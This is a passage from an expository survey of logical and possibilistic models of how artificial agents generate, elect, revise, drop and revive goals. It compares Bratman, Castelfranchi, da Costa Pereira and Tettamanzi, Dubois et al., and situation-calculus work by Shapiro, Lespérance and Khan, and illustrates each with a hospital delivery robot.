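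The definitions account for some of what Bratman describes. An executive goal controls action because nothing remains to stop it. The robot looks for a means because an intention requires an action as well as a target. It rules out conflicting options because an incompatible goal has to outrank the one it has already chosen.

Inertia is harder to explain. A goal that conflicts with others stays chosen only while the agent doesn't prefer any of the others. Suppose the robot is heading to the alarm point when a message makes the parcel seem slightly more important than the patients' safety. By definition, their safety immediately stops being a chosen goal, so the robot loses its intention. Another message a minute later could turn it around again. The air traffic system in Sydney needed intentions to avoid such constant rethinking.

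Paglieri and Castelfranchi listed commitment and inertia among the problems they still had to solve. Castelfranchi later made commitment one of the conditions for an intention, so that choosing a goal puts "a mortgage on our future decisions" and gives that goal priority over new competing goals. But he adds inertia to the definition, citing Bratman, instead of deriving it from goals and beliefs.

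Beliefs about the drawbacks of changing course are unlikely to explain all of an agent's persistence, though a defender of the model could argue that an agent will stay with its goal if it believes those drawbacks are serious enough. A person can benefit from being stubborn without believing that stubbornness is beneficial. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly write that sticking to a chosen goal saves mental resources, protects the goal from interference, and keeps up motivation when there is no immediate reward. They also note that people's attachment to their goals can often appear irrational.

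Explaining how an intention develops also doesn't require reducing it to something else. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) treats beliefs, desires and intentions as separate categories and records how they are connected. For example, the belief that a store is open may lead to a desire to buy groceries, which may lead to an intention. Someone can use the ontology to trace this path and still agree with Bratman that an intention is a distinct state. Paglieri and Castelfranchi's account of the stages can therefore be right even if their reduction fails, though the reduction is incomplete until they can explain inertia.

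### Doubts about the order of stages and the role of emotion

Paglieri and Castelfranchi were unsure whether the four stages always come in the same order, since an agent may need to plan before it can deliberate, as Thomason's holiday traveller does. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues faced the same problem when they formalised the model. Their robot must examine its plans for two goals to tell that they need too much energy, so it looks for plans during deliberation. It does not use the belief that it has a plan until the checking stage, which a goal with no plan never reaches.

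Paglieri and Castelfranchi also hypothesized that the processes run in parallel and that the sequence of stages is a reconstruction of their combined effect. If so, the table of stages is a better guide to what a goal depends on than to what happens first in someone's mind. It would still explain why the goal disappears when the smoke turns out to be steam.

Emotion raises a more serious difficulty because it challenges the postulate that every goal needs supporting beliefs. Paglieri and Castelfranchi recognised that emotional arousal might activate a goal, and that an agent might prefer one goal to another without any belief about their value. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011), a goal's value can come from reasons or from feelings. An agent can argue for value based on reasons by pointing to the goal's consequences, but it cannot argue for value based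 on feelings, which increases with the intensity of the need or emotion.

Feelings can also produce the beliefs that are supposed to support a goal. In Castelfranchi's 2022 account, someone who feels afraid may take the fear as evidence of danger, and believing there is danger then increases the fear, as in a panic attack. The goal of escaping satisfies the postulate because a belief supports it, but that belief explains very little because the fear produced it. Habits are another exception, since a driver who once had to decide to stop at a red light now does so automatically.

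The postulate therefore works better as a requirement for goals that an agent can justify than as a description of everything people want. Paglieri and Castelfranchi were also unsure how explicit the supporting beliefs must be. In their definitions, an agent either has a belief or doesn't, whereas Célia da Costa Pereira and Andrea Tettamanzi let desires depend on how strongly an agent believes something.

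### What activation presupposes

In Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues' model, a belief can activate a goal only if the robot already has a "sleeping" form of that goal and a rule for activating it. Sleeping goals contain variables, such as "take *x* to hospital", and activation fills in the variable to give "take this man to hospital". The programmer writes the sleeping goals, the rules that activate them, and the rules that class a goal as impossible. The rules for deliberation and checking are the same for every application.

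The original model has the same limitation, because a triggering belief needs an existing association and a conditional belief needs an existing conditional goal.

In the 2011 talk, Castelfranchi lists where an agent's goals can come from. Evolution or a designer may supply them, or someone may impose them from outside. An agent can learn new ends through pleasure and pain, or when a means becomes an end, as Sloman suggested. It can also discover goals by reasoning, but the list includes only instrumental goals of this kind, like the subgoals in classical planning, so new ends have to come from elsewhere.

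An agent can also adopt a goal from someone else. In Castelfranchi's definition, *X* adopts *Y*'s goal when *X* comes to have the goal because *X* believes that *Y* has it, much as Eva takes on a user's goal of booking an appointment. *X* keeps the goal only as long as *Y* has it. The belief explains which goal *X* adopts, but *X* still needs a motive for adopting it. A baker may feed customers to earn money, and partners may help each other because they share an aim. Castelfranchi thinks that people rarely adopt another person's goal without a further goal of their own.

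## Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi: computing goals from uncertain beliefs

Smoke sensors give false alarms, so the robot may have good reason to trust one only partly. Castelfranchi and Paglieri's account leaves out partial trust because it treats beliefs as all-or-nothing. In a series of papers, the computer scientists Célia da Costa Pereira and Andrea Tettamanzi worked out how strongly an agent should want something when it is unsure of the beliefs behind the desire, and how it should then choose its goals.

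### Trusting some reports more than others

*Goal Generation with Relevant and Trusted Beliefs* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2008) gives the example of a buyer choosing a house without being able to visit it. The buyer wants a house with a garden, near the town centre and not close to an airport. Three sources report that one house meets these conditions, but the buyer doesn't trust the source who mentioned the garden. If the garden matters most, the buyer may reasonably not want the house. A rule that only checks whether its conditions are true would produce the desire anyway.

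Their 2008 model gives each belief a degree between 0 and 1, equal to the agent's trust in the source, and ranks beliefs by their relevance to each desire. For example, a surgeon wants to operate if a patient is in danger of death, is not allergic to the anaesthetic, is not extremely anaemic and is not a child. A nurse (trusted to degree 0.8) reports an allergy, and a laboratory (trusted to 0.7) reports anaemia. For this decision, the surgeon counts only information she trusts completely, and she ranks the danger and the allergy as most relevant. Her own judgement that the patient is in danger is the only belief that is both completely trusted and most relevant, so she wants to operate. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi defend this result by arguing that the patient would otherwise die. But by ignoring a fairly reliable allergy warning, the surgeon also loses a reason to look for another anaesthetic.

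In this model, a report that the agent trusts to degree α raises a belief of strength *b* to *b*(1 − α) + α, and a contrary report lowers it to *b*(1 − α). If the agent believes there is smoke with strength *b*, it always believes there is no smoke with strength 1 − *b*. A robot that has heard nothing about the linen store believes there is smoke there with strength 0, so it is certain there is none. The later papers avoid this by using possibility theory, which can represent not knowing.

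### Possibility, necessity and guaranteed possibility

Possibility theory gives each possible world *w*, a complete description of how things might be, a number π(*w*) from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means nothing the agent knows counts against that world, and 0 means the agent has ruled it out. These numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. At least one world has the value 1 if the agent's beliefs are consistent, and every world does if the agent knows nothing.

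The theory uses these numbers to define three measures for a statement φ:

Possibility: Π(φ) = the highest value among the worlds where φ is true

Necessity: *N*(φ) = 1 − Π(¬φ)

Guaranteed possibility: Δ(φ) = the lowest value among the worlds where φ is true

The possibility of φ measures how well φ fits what the agent knows, and its necessity measures how far the agent has ruled out the alternatives. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi use necessity as the degree of belief. Suppose the robot gives a value of 1 to worlds with smoke and 0.3 to worlds without. It then believes to degree 0.7 that there is smoke and to degree 0 that there is none. If it gave every world a 1, both degrees would be 0, meaning it had no opinion either way.

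Guaranteed possibility is used for desires. The agent has a second set of numbers, *u*(*w*), for how satisfactory each world would be. The strength of its desire for φ is the *u*(*w*) of the least satisfactory world where φ is true. *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, by Dubois, Lorini and Prade, gives the example of someone who desires "coffee or tea". This person would enjoy either one, so the desire is as strong as the weaker of their desires for coffee and for tea.

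This definition also allows an agent to want two things together without wanting either alone. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation* (2010) uses the running example of Dr Gent, a researcher who may have to travel to Lisbon to present a paper. His desire for a plane ticket and a hotel room together has degree 0.75, but his desire for a ticket has degree 0, because in some of the worlds where he has a ticket he gets nothing else he wants.

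### From a smoke report to a desire

In the 2010 model, the agent's state consists of its beliefs and a set of rules for generating desires. When it receives a report that φ is true, from a source it trusts to degree τ, it changes the value of each world as follows:

if φ is true in *w*: π′(*w*) = π(*w*) / Π(φ)

if φ is false in *w*: π′(*w*) = min(π(*w*), 1 − τ)

The first line raises the values of the worlds that agree with the report until at least one reaches 1. If the agent had ruled out φ completely, all of these worlds get the value 1. The second line caps the values of the worlds that disagree, and the cap is lower the more the agent trusts the source.

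A rule for generating desires has the form β, ψ ⇒ φ, and means that the agent desires φ at least as much as it believes β and desires ψ. The rule's strength is the lower of the two degrees:

strength = min(belief in β, desire for ψ)

A rule can also be unconditional, with a fixed strength. The hospital robot might have three rules:

0.9 ⇒ safe

smoke, safe ⇒ alarm

0.6 ⇒ delivered

The robot wants the patients to be safe to degree 0.9 and the parcel to be in Ward 6 to degree 0.6. If it believes there is smoke and wants the patients to be safe, it wants the alarm to ring.

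Suppose the robot starts out knowing nothing, and then a sensor that it trusts to 0.7 reports smoke. Worlds with smoke keep the value 1, and the others fall to 0.3, so the robot believes there is smoke to degree 0.7. It then works out its desires in rounds, starting with a value of 0 for every world. In each round, it gives each world the strength of the strongest rule whose conclusion is true there, using the desires from the round before to calculate the strengths:

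| World | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients safe, whatever else is true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Patients not safe, alarm ringing, parcel delivered | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Patients not safe, alarm ringing, parcel not delivered | 0 | 0.7 |
| Patients not safe, alarm silent, parcel delivered | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| None of the three | 0 | 0 |

The alarm rule has no effect in the first round because the robot desires nothing yet. In the second round, the robot desires safety to degree 0.9 and believes there is smoke to degree 0.7, so the rule has a strength of 0.7. The third round changes nothing, so the program stops. The lowest value among the worlds where the alarm rings is now 0.7, which is how strongly the robot desires the alarm.

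Later, a porter whom the robot trusts to 0.9 reports that there is no smoke:

| | Possibility of smoke | Possibility of no smoke | Belief in smoke | Desire for the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the sensor's report | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| After the porter's denial | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the robot stops believing there is smoke, its desire for the alarm disappears too. The same calculation generates, weakens and removes desires, and the agent chooses its goals from the desires it has at the time. If the porter had cast doubt on the delivery instead, the desire for the alarm would not have changed.

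This simplicity is also a limitation, because the agent's state does not include the goals it has already chosen. A robot on its way to the alarm point would give that goal no extra weight when the next message arrived. Cohen and Levesque's question of what entitles an agent to drop a goal therefore does not arise, and nothing in the model corresponds to the inertia Bratman attributed to intentions.

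### Rules that depend only on a belief

The alarm rule requires both a belief and a desire. To make the robot raise the alarm on any smoke report, a designer would need a rule with no desire condition, and the choice of what to write in place of that condition matters. The 2010 paper uses a tautology, a statement that is true in every world. Logicians often do this because a tautology adds no requirement.

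This has the opposite effect for desires. An agent desires a tautology only as much as it likes the worst world, and for the hospital robot that degree is 0. The rule's strength would be the lower of 0.7 and 0, so the rule would never produce a desire. Dr Gent's rules for paying his conference fee and for presenting his paper both have this form. Taken literally, they would leave him with no desires, yet the 2010 paper reports that he desires to pay the fee to degree 1 and to present the paper to degree 0.75.

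Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, in *Syntactic Possibilistic Goal Generation* (2014), put a contradiction there instead. No world makes a contradiction true, so no world can lower its guaranteed possibility, which is 1 by convention. A rule such as "smoke, contradiction ⇒ alarm" is then as strong as the belief in smoke, and the calculation gives Dr Gent the desires that the 2010 paper reported.

The 2014 paper also makes the calculation more practical. The number of possible worlds doubles with every fact the agent can represent, so a robot with 30 facts would have more than a billion worlds to evaluate in each round. The 2014 program instead works on a list of desires and their strengths. For the hospital robot, the list contains "safe" at 0.9 and "delivered" at 0.6 after the first round, and the second round adds "alarm" at 0.7. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi prove that this method always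 gives each world the same degree of satisfaction as the earlier one. The time needed to find the strength of a desire that isn't on the list can still grow exponentially with the list's length, but they expect most applications to need only a few rules.

### When a weak denial cancels a strong report

The robot in the example was right to believe the porter, whom it trusted more than the sensor. But if it had trusted the porter only to degree 0.1, the first line of the formula would still have divided the value of the worlds without smoke, 0.3, by itself, giving 1. The robot's belief in smoke would have fallen from 0.7 to 0, and it would have stopped wanting the alarm. The formula gives the same result even for a source the robot trusts to degree 0.

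In *Hybrid Possibilistic Conditioning for Revision under Weighted Inputs*, Benferhat, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi compare this way of changing beliefs with seven others. In one of their examples, an agent believes something to degree 0.3 and receives a contrary report that it trusts to 0.2. All eight methods reduce the original belief to 0 and give the agent a belief of 0.2 in the opposite. All eight require whatever a report states to become fully possible, and an agent cannot believe the opposite of something fully possible. The agent therefore always ends up believing the most recent report, and trust determines only how strongly. The 2008 formula behaves better here, since a denial that the robot trusts to 0.1 would only lower its belief in smoke from 0.7 to 0.63.

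The 2010 model also forgets why the agent held a belief. Suppose it turns out that the porter was looking at a different linen store. The sensor's report should count again, but the robot no longer has any record of it and would need a new one. Da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata, in *Changing One's Mind*, acknowledge that the 2010 approach cannot handle such cases satisfactorily. They propose that the agent keep every argument it has heard, and accept each one only as far as it trusts the source and rejects the arguments against it:

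acceptance of *A* = min(trust in *A*'s source, 1 − acceptance of the strongest argument attacking *A*)

Their example is a murder trial. The judge at first fully accepts an argument that John is innocent. A witness then says that he saw John kill Mary, which reduces acceptance of that argument to 0. A second witness says that he and John were at the theatre at the time. The judge trusts both witnesses completely, so this defeats the first witness's argument and restores acceptance of the argument for innocence to 1. Finally, a coroner who is usually drunk, and whom the judge trusts only to 0.3, says that Mary died before the show began. Because the judge trusts the coroner so little, acceptance of the theatre argument falls only to 0.7. Acceptance of the first witness's argument rises to 0.3, and acceptance of the argument for innocence falls to 0.7. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues apply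 the method only to beliefs and leave desires and goals for future work.

### Electing goals

Wanting the alarm to ring does not yet make it one of the robot's goals. In the 2010 model, the agent "elects" its goals by comparing sets of desires. It considers only the sets that are most possible given its beliefs, and chooses the one it desires most. For a level of possibility γ, the elected set is:

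*G*<sub>γ</sub> = the set *S* with the highest Δ(*S*), among those with Π(*S*) ≥ γ

The agent uses the highest γ at which it can find such a set. Here Δ(*S*) is the value of the least satisfactory world in which every desire in *S* comes true. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi describe such agents as pragmatic and risk-averse.

After the smoke report, every world where the patients are safe has a value of 0.9. The set {safe} therefore scores 0.9, and so does any set that adds the alarm or the delivery. If the robot believes that each of these combinations is fully possible, the rule does not determine which to choose. Once the robot has satisfied its strongest desire, satisfying others does not raise the score.

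The tie matters most when the robot has time to ring the alarm or deliver the parcel, but not both. It desires the alarm more, yet {safe, alarm} and {safe, delivered} have the same score. Dr Gent's choice has the same problem. Paying the fee scores 1, as does paying it and presenting the paper, and both are fully possible.

The 2010 program breaks ties by choosing the least specific goal, so Dr Gent elects only to pay the fee and the robot elects only "safe". The reasoning is that a less specific goal is at least as likely to be achievable, so looking for a more detailed one with the same score would waste time. This makes some sense for Dr Gent, because the co-author who was supposed to go to Lisbon might still change his mind and go. But it leaves the robot without the goal of ringing the alarm or the goal of delivering the parcel.

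The 2014 paper scores a set by its weakest member. This removes the tie among these sets, but {safe} scores higher than every larger one, so the robot again elects neither the alarm nor the delivery. It would elect the alarm only if it trusted the smoke report to a degree of at least 0.9, which would make its desire for the alarm as strong as its desire for safety. Even with no smoke, it would not elect the delivery as long as it considered safety fully possible.

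The 2008 paper had suggested several ways to compare sets of desires, one of which does better. It multiplies the strength of each desire by a utility that the designer provides and adds up the results. With a utility of 1 for every desire, the three methods give these scores:

| Set of goals | 2010: least satisfactory world | 2014: weakest member | 2008: sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {safe} | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
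| {safe, alarm} | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| {safe, delivered} | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| {safe, alarm, delivered} | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

With the sum, the robot does all three if it can, and otherwise chooses the alarm over the parcel. But using the sum requires the designer to put the values of different goals on a common scale, as in planning with optional goals.

Electing only "safe" does no harm if the planner has information about what alarms do, because it can then derive ringing the alarm as a subgoal of making the patients safe. In that case, the robot didn't need a rule for wanting to ring the alarm. Without that information, the rule is the robot's only link between smoke and alarms, and electing only "safe" discards the desire the rule produced.

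The 2008 paper also required the elected set of goals to have a plan that was sufficiently certain to succeed, though it did not say how to find the best such set. In the 2010 and 2014 models, by contrast, the planner receives the goals only after the election. An agent can therefore elect a goal that fits its beliefs but that it has no way to achieve, like Thomason's traveller choosing places to visit before looking at the fares.

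### Wanting to marry both Sue and Sally

Suppose a man wants to marry Sue and wants to marry Sally, each to degree 0.8, and is certain that he can't marry both. The desires conflict only because of this belief, so a test of their logical consistency would let him adopt both as goals.

The 2010 model tests sets of desires against the agent's beliefs instead. Every world in which he marries both women has a possibility of 0, so the rule excludes that pair of goals. He can still choose marrying Sue or marrying Sally as a goal, and the two options tie. The program returns the least specific goal, "marry Sue or Sally", and leaves the choice to the planner.

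The 2014 program loses this safeguard. It treats all desires of a given strength as a group and checks only whether at least one is sufficiently possible. Marrying Sue is possible, so the program elects both marriages as goals.

Possibility also has strict priority over desire in the 2010 rule. Suppose the man wants to marry Sue to degree 0.9 and Sally to degree 0.2, but he has heard a rumour that Sue would refuse, which he trusts to degree 0.1. The rumour lowers the possibility of marrying Sue to 0.9, while the possibility of marrying Sally is 1. The rule therefore excludes marrying Sue as a goal in its own right, whereas an agent that weighed its chances against its desires would propose to her.

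In this model, an agent's beliefs limit its goals but don't fully determine them. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi prove that an agent can elect a goal without believing it will be achieved, and that it need not adopt as a goal everything it believes will happen. For example, Rao and Georgeff's dental patient can elect to have the filling without electing the pain it causes, because no rule generates a desire for pain.

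### Revising desires directly

A man might also want to marry Sue and want not to marry her. This is harder for the 2010 model, even though it allows inconsistent desires. If both desires have a strength of 0.8, every world satisfies one or the other and so has a value of at least 0.8. By the definition of desire, the man then wants everything to at least that degree, including a fire in the linen store.

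Dubois, Lorini and Prade regard desiring everything as the equivalent of believing a contradiction. They propose that an agent revise its desires when it would otherwise desire everything, much as it revises its beliefs to keep them consistent. The agent has a ranking of its desires by strength, which they call hedonic entrenchment, instead of calculating its desires from its beliefs. When it acquires a new desire, it uses this ranking to decide which old ones to give up.

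Suppose someone wants to live alone to degree 0.8 and wants a dog to degree 0.6, and then comes to want very strongly not to live alone. If she kept all three desires, every world would satisfy her to at least degree 0.8. The revision keeps only the old desires stronger than 0.8, so she stops wanting to live alone. She also stops wanting a dog, even though that desire had nothing to do with the conflict. If she had wanted the dog to degree 0.9, she would have kept that desire.

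Dubois and colleagues would not make the other man give up his desire for Sue or Sally. He does not want everything, because a world in which he marries neither of them doesn't satisfy him. In their view, facts about what is possible matter when an agent adopts goals, but not when it revises its desires. They adapt an example about someone who likes sushi and intends to eat it at a particular restaurant. If she learns that the fish may not be fresh, she orders something else, but she still likes sushi. *The Strength of Desires* takes the same approach and also separates desires from goals.

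Dubois and colleagues use "desire" to mean something closer to a lasting taste. The robot, by contrast, wants the alarm only while it believes there is smoke. The 2010 rules explain why the porter's denial should remove that desire, and direct revision does not. But the rules cannot resolve a direct contradiction between two desires, so an agent could need both methods.

Two desires can be less satisfying together than apart, even when they don't conflict. The 2010 model rules this out, since adding a desire to a set can never lower the set's score. Dubois and colleagues make the same assumption for someone who likes both cheese and wine, but point out that it fails if the wine is corked. Dubois, Lorini and Prade make a first attempt to model such cases in *Nonmonotonic desires*.

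### Where the rules come from

Direct revision begins when a new desire arrives, so it needs an account of what produced that desire. Dubois and colleagues suggest that thirst may make a person want a glass of water, and that believing it is sunny may make them want to go for a walk. They say the designer of an artificial agent should specify what activates its desires. Their example is a robot that looks after an elderly person and acquires the desire to give them their medicine every day at 4 pm.

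The 2008 model represents a new desire that does not depend on beliefs or other desires as an unconditional rule, which replaces any earlier unconditional rule for the same desire. If the hospital decided that deliveries mattered less, someone could replace "0.6 ⇒ delivered" with "0.2 ⇒ delivered", and the robot's desires for safety and the alarm would not change. The program can calculate the consequences of the new rule, but it cannot work out that deliveries should matter less.

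Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi describe the desire-generation rules as the agent's "program". SourceForge's *KOBDIG* (2012), a page for an unfinished software project based on their model, states that the agent forms its beliefs from partly trusted sources and generates its desires and goals from those beliefs and "user-provided desire-generation rules". In the hospital, the sensor and the porter would supply information about smoke, but the user would have to insert both the rule that connects smoke with the alarm and the 0.9 that makes the robot care whether the patients are safe.

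## Goal change in the situation calculus: adopting, dropping and reviving goals

Most of the hospital robot's goals would come from people's requests. In da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's model, a request would have to take the form of a new rule for generating desires, and the model would not record who made it. Yves Lespérance, a computer scientist at York University in Toronto, and several other researchers have instead treated requests and cancellations as actions. They use the situation calculus, a logic that John McCarthy introduced in the 1960s to describe how the world changes as agents act.

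### Situations, knowledge and wants

A state in STRIPS is a set of facts. A situation in the situation calculus is a history, made up of a starting point and every action since then. *S*₀ is the actual starting situation, and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. When the robot has loaded the parcel and left the pharmacy, it is in this situation:

do(leave, do(load, *S*₀))

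Different histories are different situations, even if they leave everything in the same place. The parcel ends up on the robot whether it is loaded once or loaded, unloaded and loaded again, but the resulting situations differ. This helps with reasoning about goals because the history includes who asked for what, and when.

For each fact that can change, the designer writes an axiom stating exactly when it is true after an action:

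onRobot(parcel, do(*a*, *s*)) ≡ *a* = load ∨ (onRobot(parcel, *s*) ∧ *a* ≠ unload)

The parcel is on the robot if the robot has just loaded it, or if it was already there and the robot has not just unloaded it. The designer doesn't have to add that ringing the alarm or taking the lift doesn't change whether the parcel is on the robot. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) explains that axioms of this form also let a program turn a question about a later situation into one about the initial situation, which an ordinary theorem prover can answer.

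The robot may not know which situation it is in. The logic represents its knowledge by a relation *K*, which picks out the situations the robot could be in, given what it knows. The robot knows something if it is true in all of these situations. If someone tells the robot that there is smoke, *K* no longer picks out situations without smoke.

Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, in *Goal Change* (2005), represent what an agent wants by a second relation, *W*, which picks out the situations in which everything the agent wants is true. If someone wants to be a millionaire, they are a millionaire in all of these situations, however far off that may be. Because a situation includes its whole history, each one amounts to a course of events that the agent would be content with, or a "wanted future". *W* doesn't depend on what the agent knows, so some wanted futures may no longer be possible. The definition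 of a goal therefore combines the two relations:

Goal(ψ, *s*) ≡ ψ is true of (*s*″, *s*′) whenever *W*(*s*′, *s*), *K*(*s*″, *s*) and *s*″ ⪯ *s*′

Here *s*″ is a situation the agent might be in now, *s*′ is the end of a wanted future, and *s*″ ⪯ *s*′ means this future passes through *s*″. So ψ is a goal if it holds in every wanted future that is still open as far as the agent knows.

Under this definition, the robot can acquire a goal by learning something, even if what it wants stays the same. Suppose the hospital asked it to ring the alarm if there was smoke. In every future the robot wants that has smoke, the alarm then rings. When the robot learns that there is smoke, those are the only wanted futures still possible, so ringing the alarm becomes a goal.

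### Requests and cancellations

In this model, a request removes every wanted future in which it is unmet. When the pharmacist asks for the parcel to be in Ward 6 by noon, the robot discards the futures in which it is not there by noon. All the remaining futures include the delivery, so the delivery is now a goal. The robot ignores a request that conflicts with a goal it already has. Shapiro and colleagues prove that any other request succeeds. For a requester *r*:

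¬Goal(¬ψ, *s*) → Goal(ψ, do(request(*r*, ψ), *s*))

By the expansion theorem, a request for ψ gives the agent the goal that ψ, unless it already has the goal that ψ be false. This exception is necessary because accepting two incompatible requests could leave no futures that the agent wants. Every statement is true of all members of an empty set, so the agent would then have every statement as a goal.

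Shapiro and colleagues call such agents "maximally cooperative", but when requests conflict, the agent always keeps the earlier one. Suppose the robot has already been asked to deliver the parcel when a laboratory technician asks it to collect blood samples by noon, and it doesn't have time to do both. It refuses the technician, and it would refuse its owner too. Shapiro and colleagues suggest giving some people's requests more weight, but leave this for future work.

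A goal then lasts until someone cancels it, with one qualification:

Goal(ψ, *s*) ∧ *a* is not a cancellation ∧ Know(if ψ holds, it still holds after *a*, *s*) → Goal(ψ, do(*a*, *s*))

The qualification in this persistence theorem covers goals that depend on the present moment. For example, if an agent's goal is to fetch coffee as its very next action, doing anything else first makes the goal impossible to achieve.

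Only the requester can cancel a request. Cancelling it restores the futures the agent wanted just before the request, then reapplies any later requests. In the simplest case, the agent has one goal, accepts a request, and receives no other requests or cancellations before the requester withdraws it. Shapiro and colleagues prove that the agent then ends up with exactly its original goal, provided the passage of time does not affect that goal. To state this, they need a separate notion of an agent's "only goal", because their basic definition also counts each part of a combined goal as a goal. Under that definition, someone who wants to be holding a defused bomb also counts as wanting to hold the bomb.

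This method uses the history to identify what to undo, so it needs no ranking, unlike Dubois, Lorini and Prade's direct revision of desires. Shapiro and colleagues apply it to scheduling meetings. The organising program asks each participant's software agent to adopt the goal that its owner attend. If any agent declines because of an earlier meeting, the program cancels the request to every agent, and those that had accepted drop the goal.

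According to Shapiro and colleagues, cancelling a request gives the agent the goals it would have had if the request had never been made, but their definition does not quite achieve this. When the logic reapplies later requests, it checks each one against the goals the agent actually had when that request arrived. The technician's request arrived while the robot still had the goal of delivering the parcel, so the request still counts as refused after the pharmacist cancels the delivery, and the technician has to ask again.

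Impossible goals cause worse trouble. Suppose the robot learns that the only door to Ward 6 will stay locked until noon. Nobody has cancelled the delivery, so the robot still wants only futures that include it, and none of those is possible any more. By the definition of a goal, the robot now has every goal, including the goal that the alarm stay silent. If someone asks it to ring the alarm, it refuses because the request conflicts with that goal. It will refuse every other request for the same reason until the pharmacist cancels the delivery.

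### Dropping an impossible goal and readopting it

Shapiro and Brewka, in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (2007), changed the model to deal with impossible goals. They also replaced knowledge, which is always true, with beliefs, which the agent may later revise. Their agent keeps a record of every request that nobody has cancelled, and works out in each situation which ones to pursue. It goes through them in order of priority and selects each request that it believes it can satisfy together with those it has already selected. Shapiro and Brewka prove that the resulting goals are always consistent, and that the agent never has a goal it believes to be impossible. With Ev for "eventually":

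Bel(¬Ev ψ, *s*) → ¬Goal(Ev ψ, *s*)

When the robot comes to believe that it can't reach Ward 6 by noon, it drops the goal of delivering the parcel, but the pharmacist's request stays on record. If a caretaker then unlocks the door, the robot realises that it was mistaken and can readopt the goal without anyone repeating the request. It may still not do so if the delivery conflicts with a more important goal. Shapiro and Brewka say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to allow for this change of mind. Cohen and Levesque's commitment rule has no provision for reviving a dropped goal.

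The record also solves the technician's problem. In this model, the robot records the request for samples even though it conflicts with the delivery, and can select that request once the pharmacist cancels the delivery.

Shapiro and Brewka only sketch how an agent should drop goals it has achieved. The agent would check whether it believes the goal has remained unachieved since it was last requested. If the robot thinks it has delivered the parcel, it drops the goal. If it then finds out that it went to Ward 9 by mistake, the goal comes back.

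Their definition doesn't work properly when the robot discovers that something it was certain of is false. A request removes unwanted futures only from the situations the robot believes possible when the request arrives. Suppose the robot is certain that the lift is working when the pharmacist asks for the delivery, and then finds it broken. The robot must now be in a situation it had ruled out, from which the request removed no futures. Some of that situation's futures include a delivery by the ramp and others include no delivery, so under the definition the delivery is no longer a goal. The 2005 model avoids this problem because knowledge only grows, so the robot never has to return to a situation it has ruled out. Applying each request to all situations, whether or not the robot believes them possible, would probably fix the definition.

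### Ranked goals that become inactive

Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, give every goal its own rank, with 0 as the most important. The goals on the list may conflict with one another, or be impossible. The agent goes down the list and narrows the set of futures it will pursue. Let *R*ₙ be the futures that satisfy the goal at rank *n* and are still open as far as the agent knows. The futures chosen after considering that rank are:

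*C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ ∩ *R*ₙ if this set is not empty, and *C*ₙ₋₁ otherwise

The agent starts with all the futures that are still open. A goal is active if it narrows this set without emptying it. Otherwise it is inactive, but it keeps its place on the agent's list of goals.

Suppose the robot has three errands to finish by noon. In order of importance, they are to take the parcel to Ward 6, collect the blood samples from a laboratory across the site, and check the linen store, which is on the way to the ward. It has time for the parcel and the linen store, but the trip to the laboratory would take all morning. When it reaches the ward, it finds the door locked, with a notice saying the ward is closed until noon. The robot leaves, but before it has gone far, a caretaker opens the door.

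| Rank | Goal | At the start | Door found locked | Door opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parcel in Ward 6 | Active | Inactive (impossible) | Active |
| 1 | Samples collected | Inactive (conflicts with the parcel) | Active | Inactive (conflicts with the parcel) |
| 2 | Linen store checked | Active | Inactive (conflicts with the samples) | Active |

At the start, the robot chooses the futures in which it delivers the parcel. It doesn't collect the samples in any of these futures, so it skips that goal. It checks the linen store in some of them, so it keeps that goal. Once the door is locked, no possible future includes a delivery, so the robot skips the delivery and chooses the samples. Choosing the samples rules out checking the linen store, even though the robot could still get there. When the door opens, the same calculation restores the original choice without anyone having to repeat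 a request or delete a goal.

The last column of the table requires beliefs that can be wrong, as in Shapiro and Brewka's model. Khan and Lespérance use knowledge, so if the robot knew that the door would stay locked until noon, it would stay locked. If the robot knew only that the door was currently locked, someone would still open it in time in some futures, and the middle column would be the same as the first. Khan and Lespérance's model does cover the revival of the samples goal, which becomes active when the more important goal blocking it fails. They expect much of their logic to work for beliefs too, but leave this for future work.

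An agent can also change the list itself. When it adopts a goal at a given rank, the goals at that rank and below move down one place. An earlier version, in Khan and Lespérance's *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, put new goals at the bottom, which would have placed a request to ring the alarm behind every errand. Dropping a goal removes it from the list, so the robot can distinguish a goal it has given up from one it cannot pursue at the moment.

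*Rational Agents* (Khan 2018) describes how dropping a goal affects its subgoals. The agent stores a subgoal together with its parent, so "take the lift" goes on the list as "deliver the parcel and take the lift". Dropping the delivery goal removes every entry that includes it, so the agent also drops the goal of taking the lift. If the agent drops only the goal of taking the lift, it keeps the delivery goal, since it could use the ramp instead.

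This agent is only weakly committed to its goals. When the robot found the ward door locked, it stopped pursuing the linen store goal, although it had not achieved that goal, could still have achieved it, and had not been told to drop it. Cohen and Levesque's rule would not have allowed this. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that their agent's chosen goals are less persistent than intentions in Bratman's sense, because the agent looks for the best set of goals at every step. Khan therefore offers a second version, a "committed" agent that keeps its intentions even when it could pursue a more important, conflicting goal. A committed robot on its way to the laboratory would not turn back for a more important errand. Khan hoped to develop an agent between the two, which would reconsider its goals only under suitable conditions.

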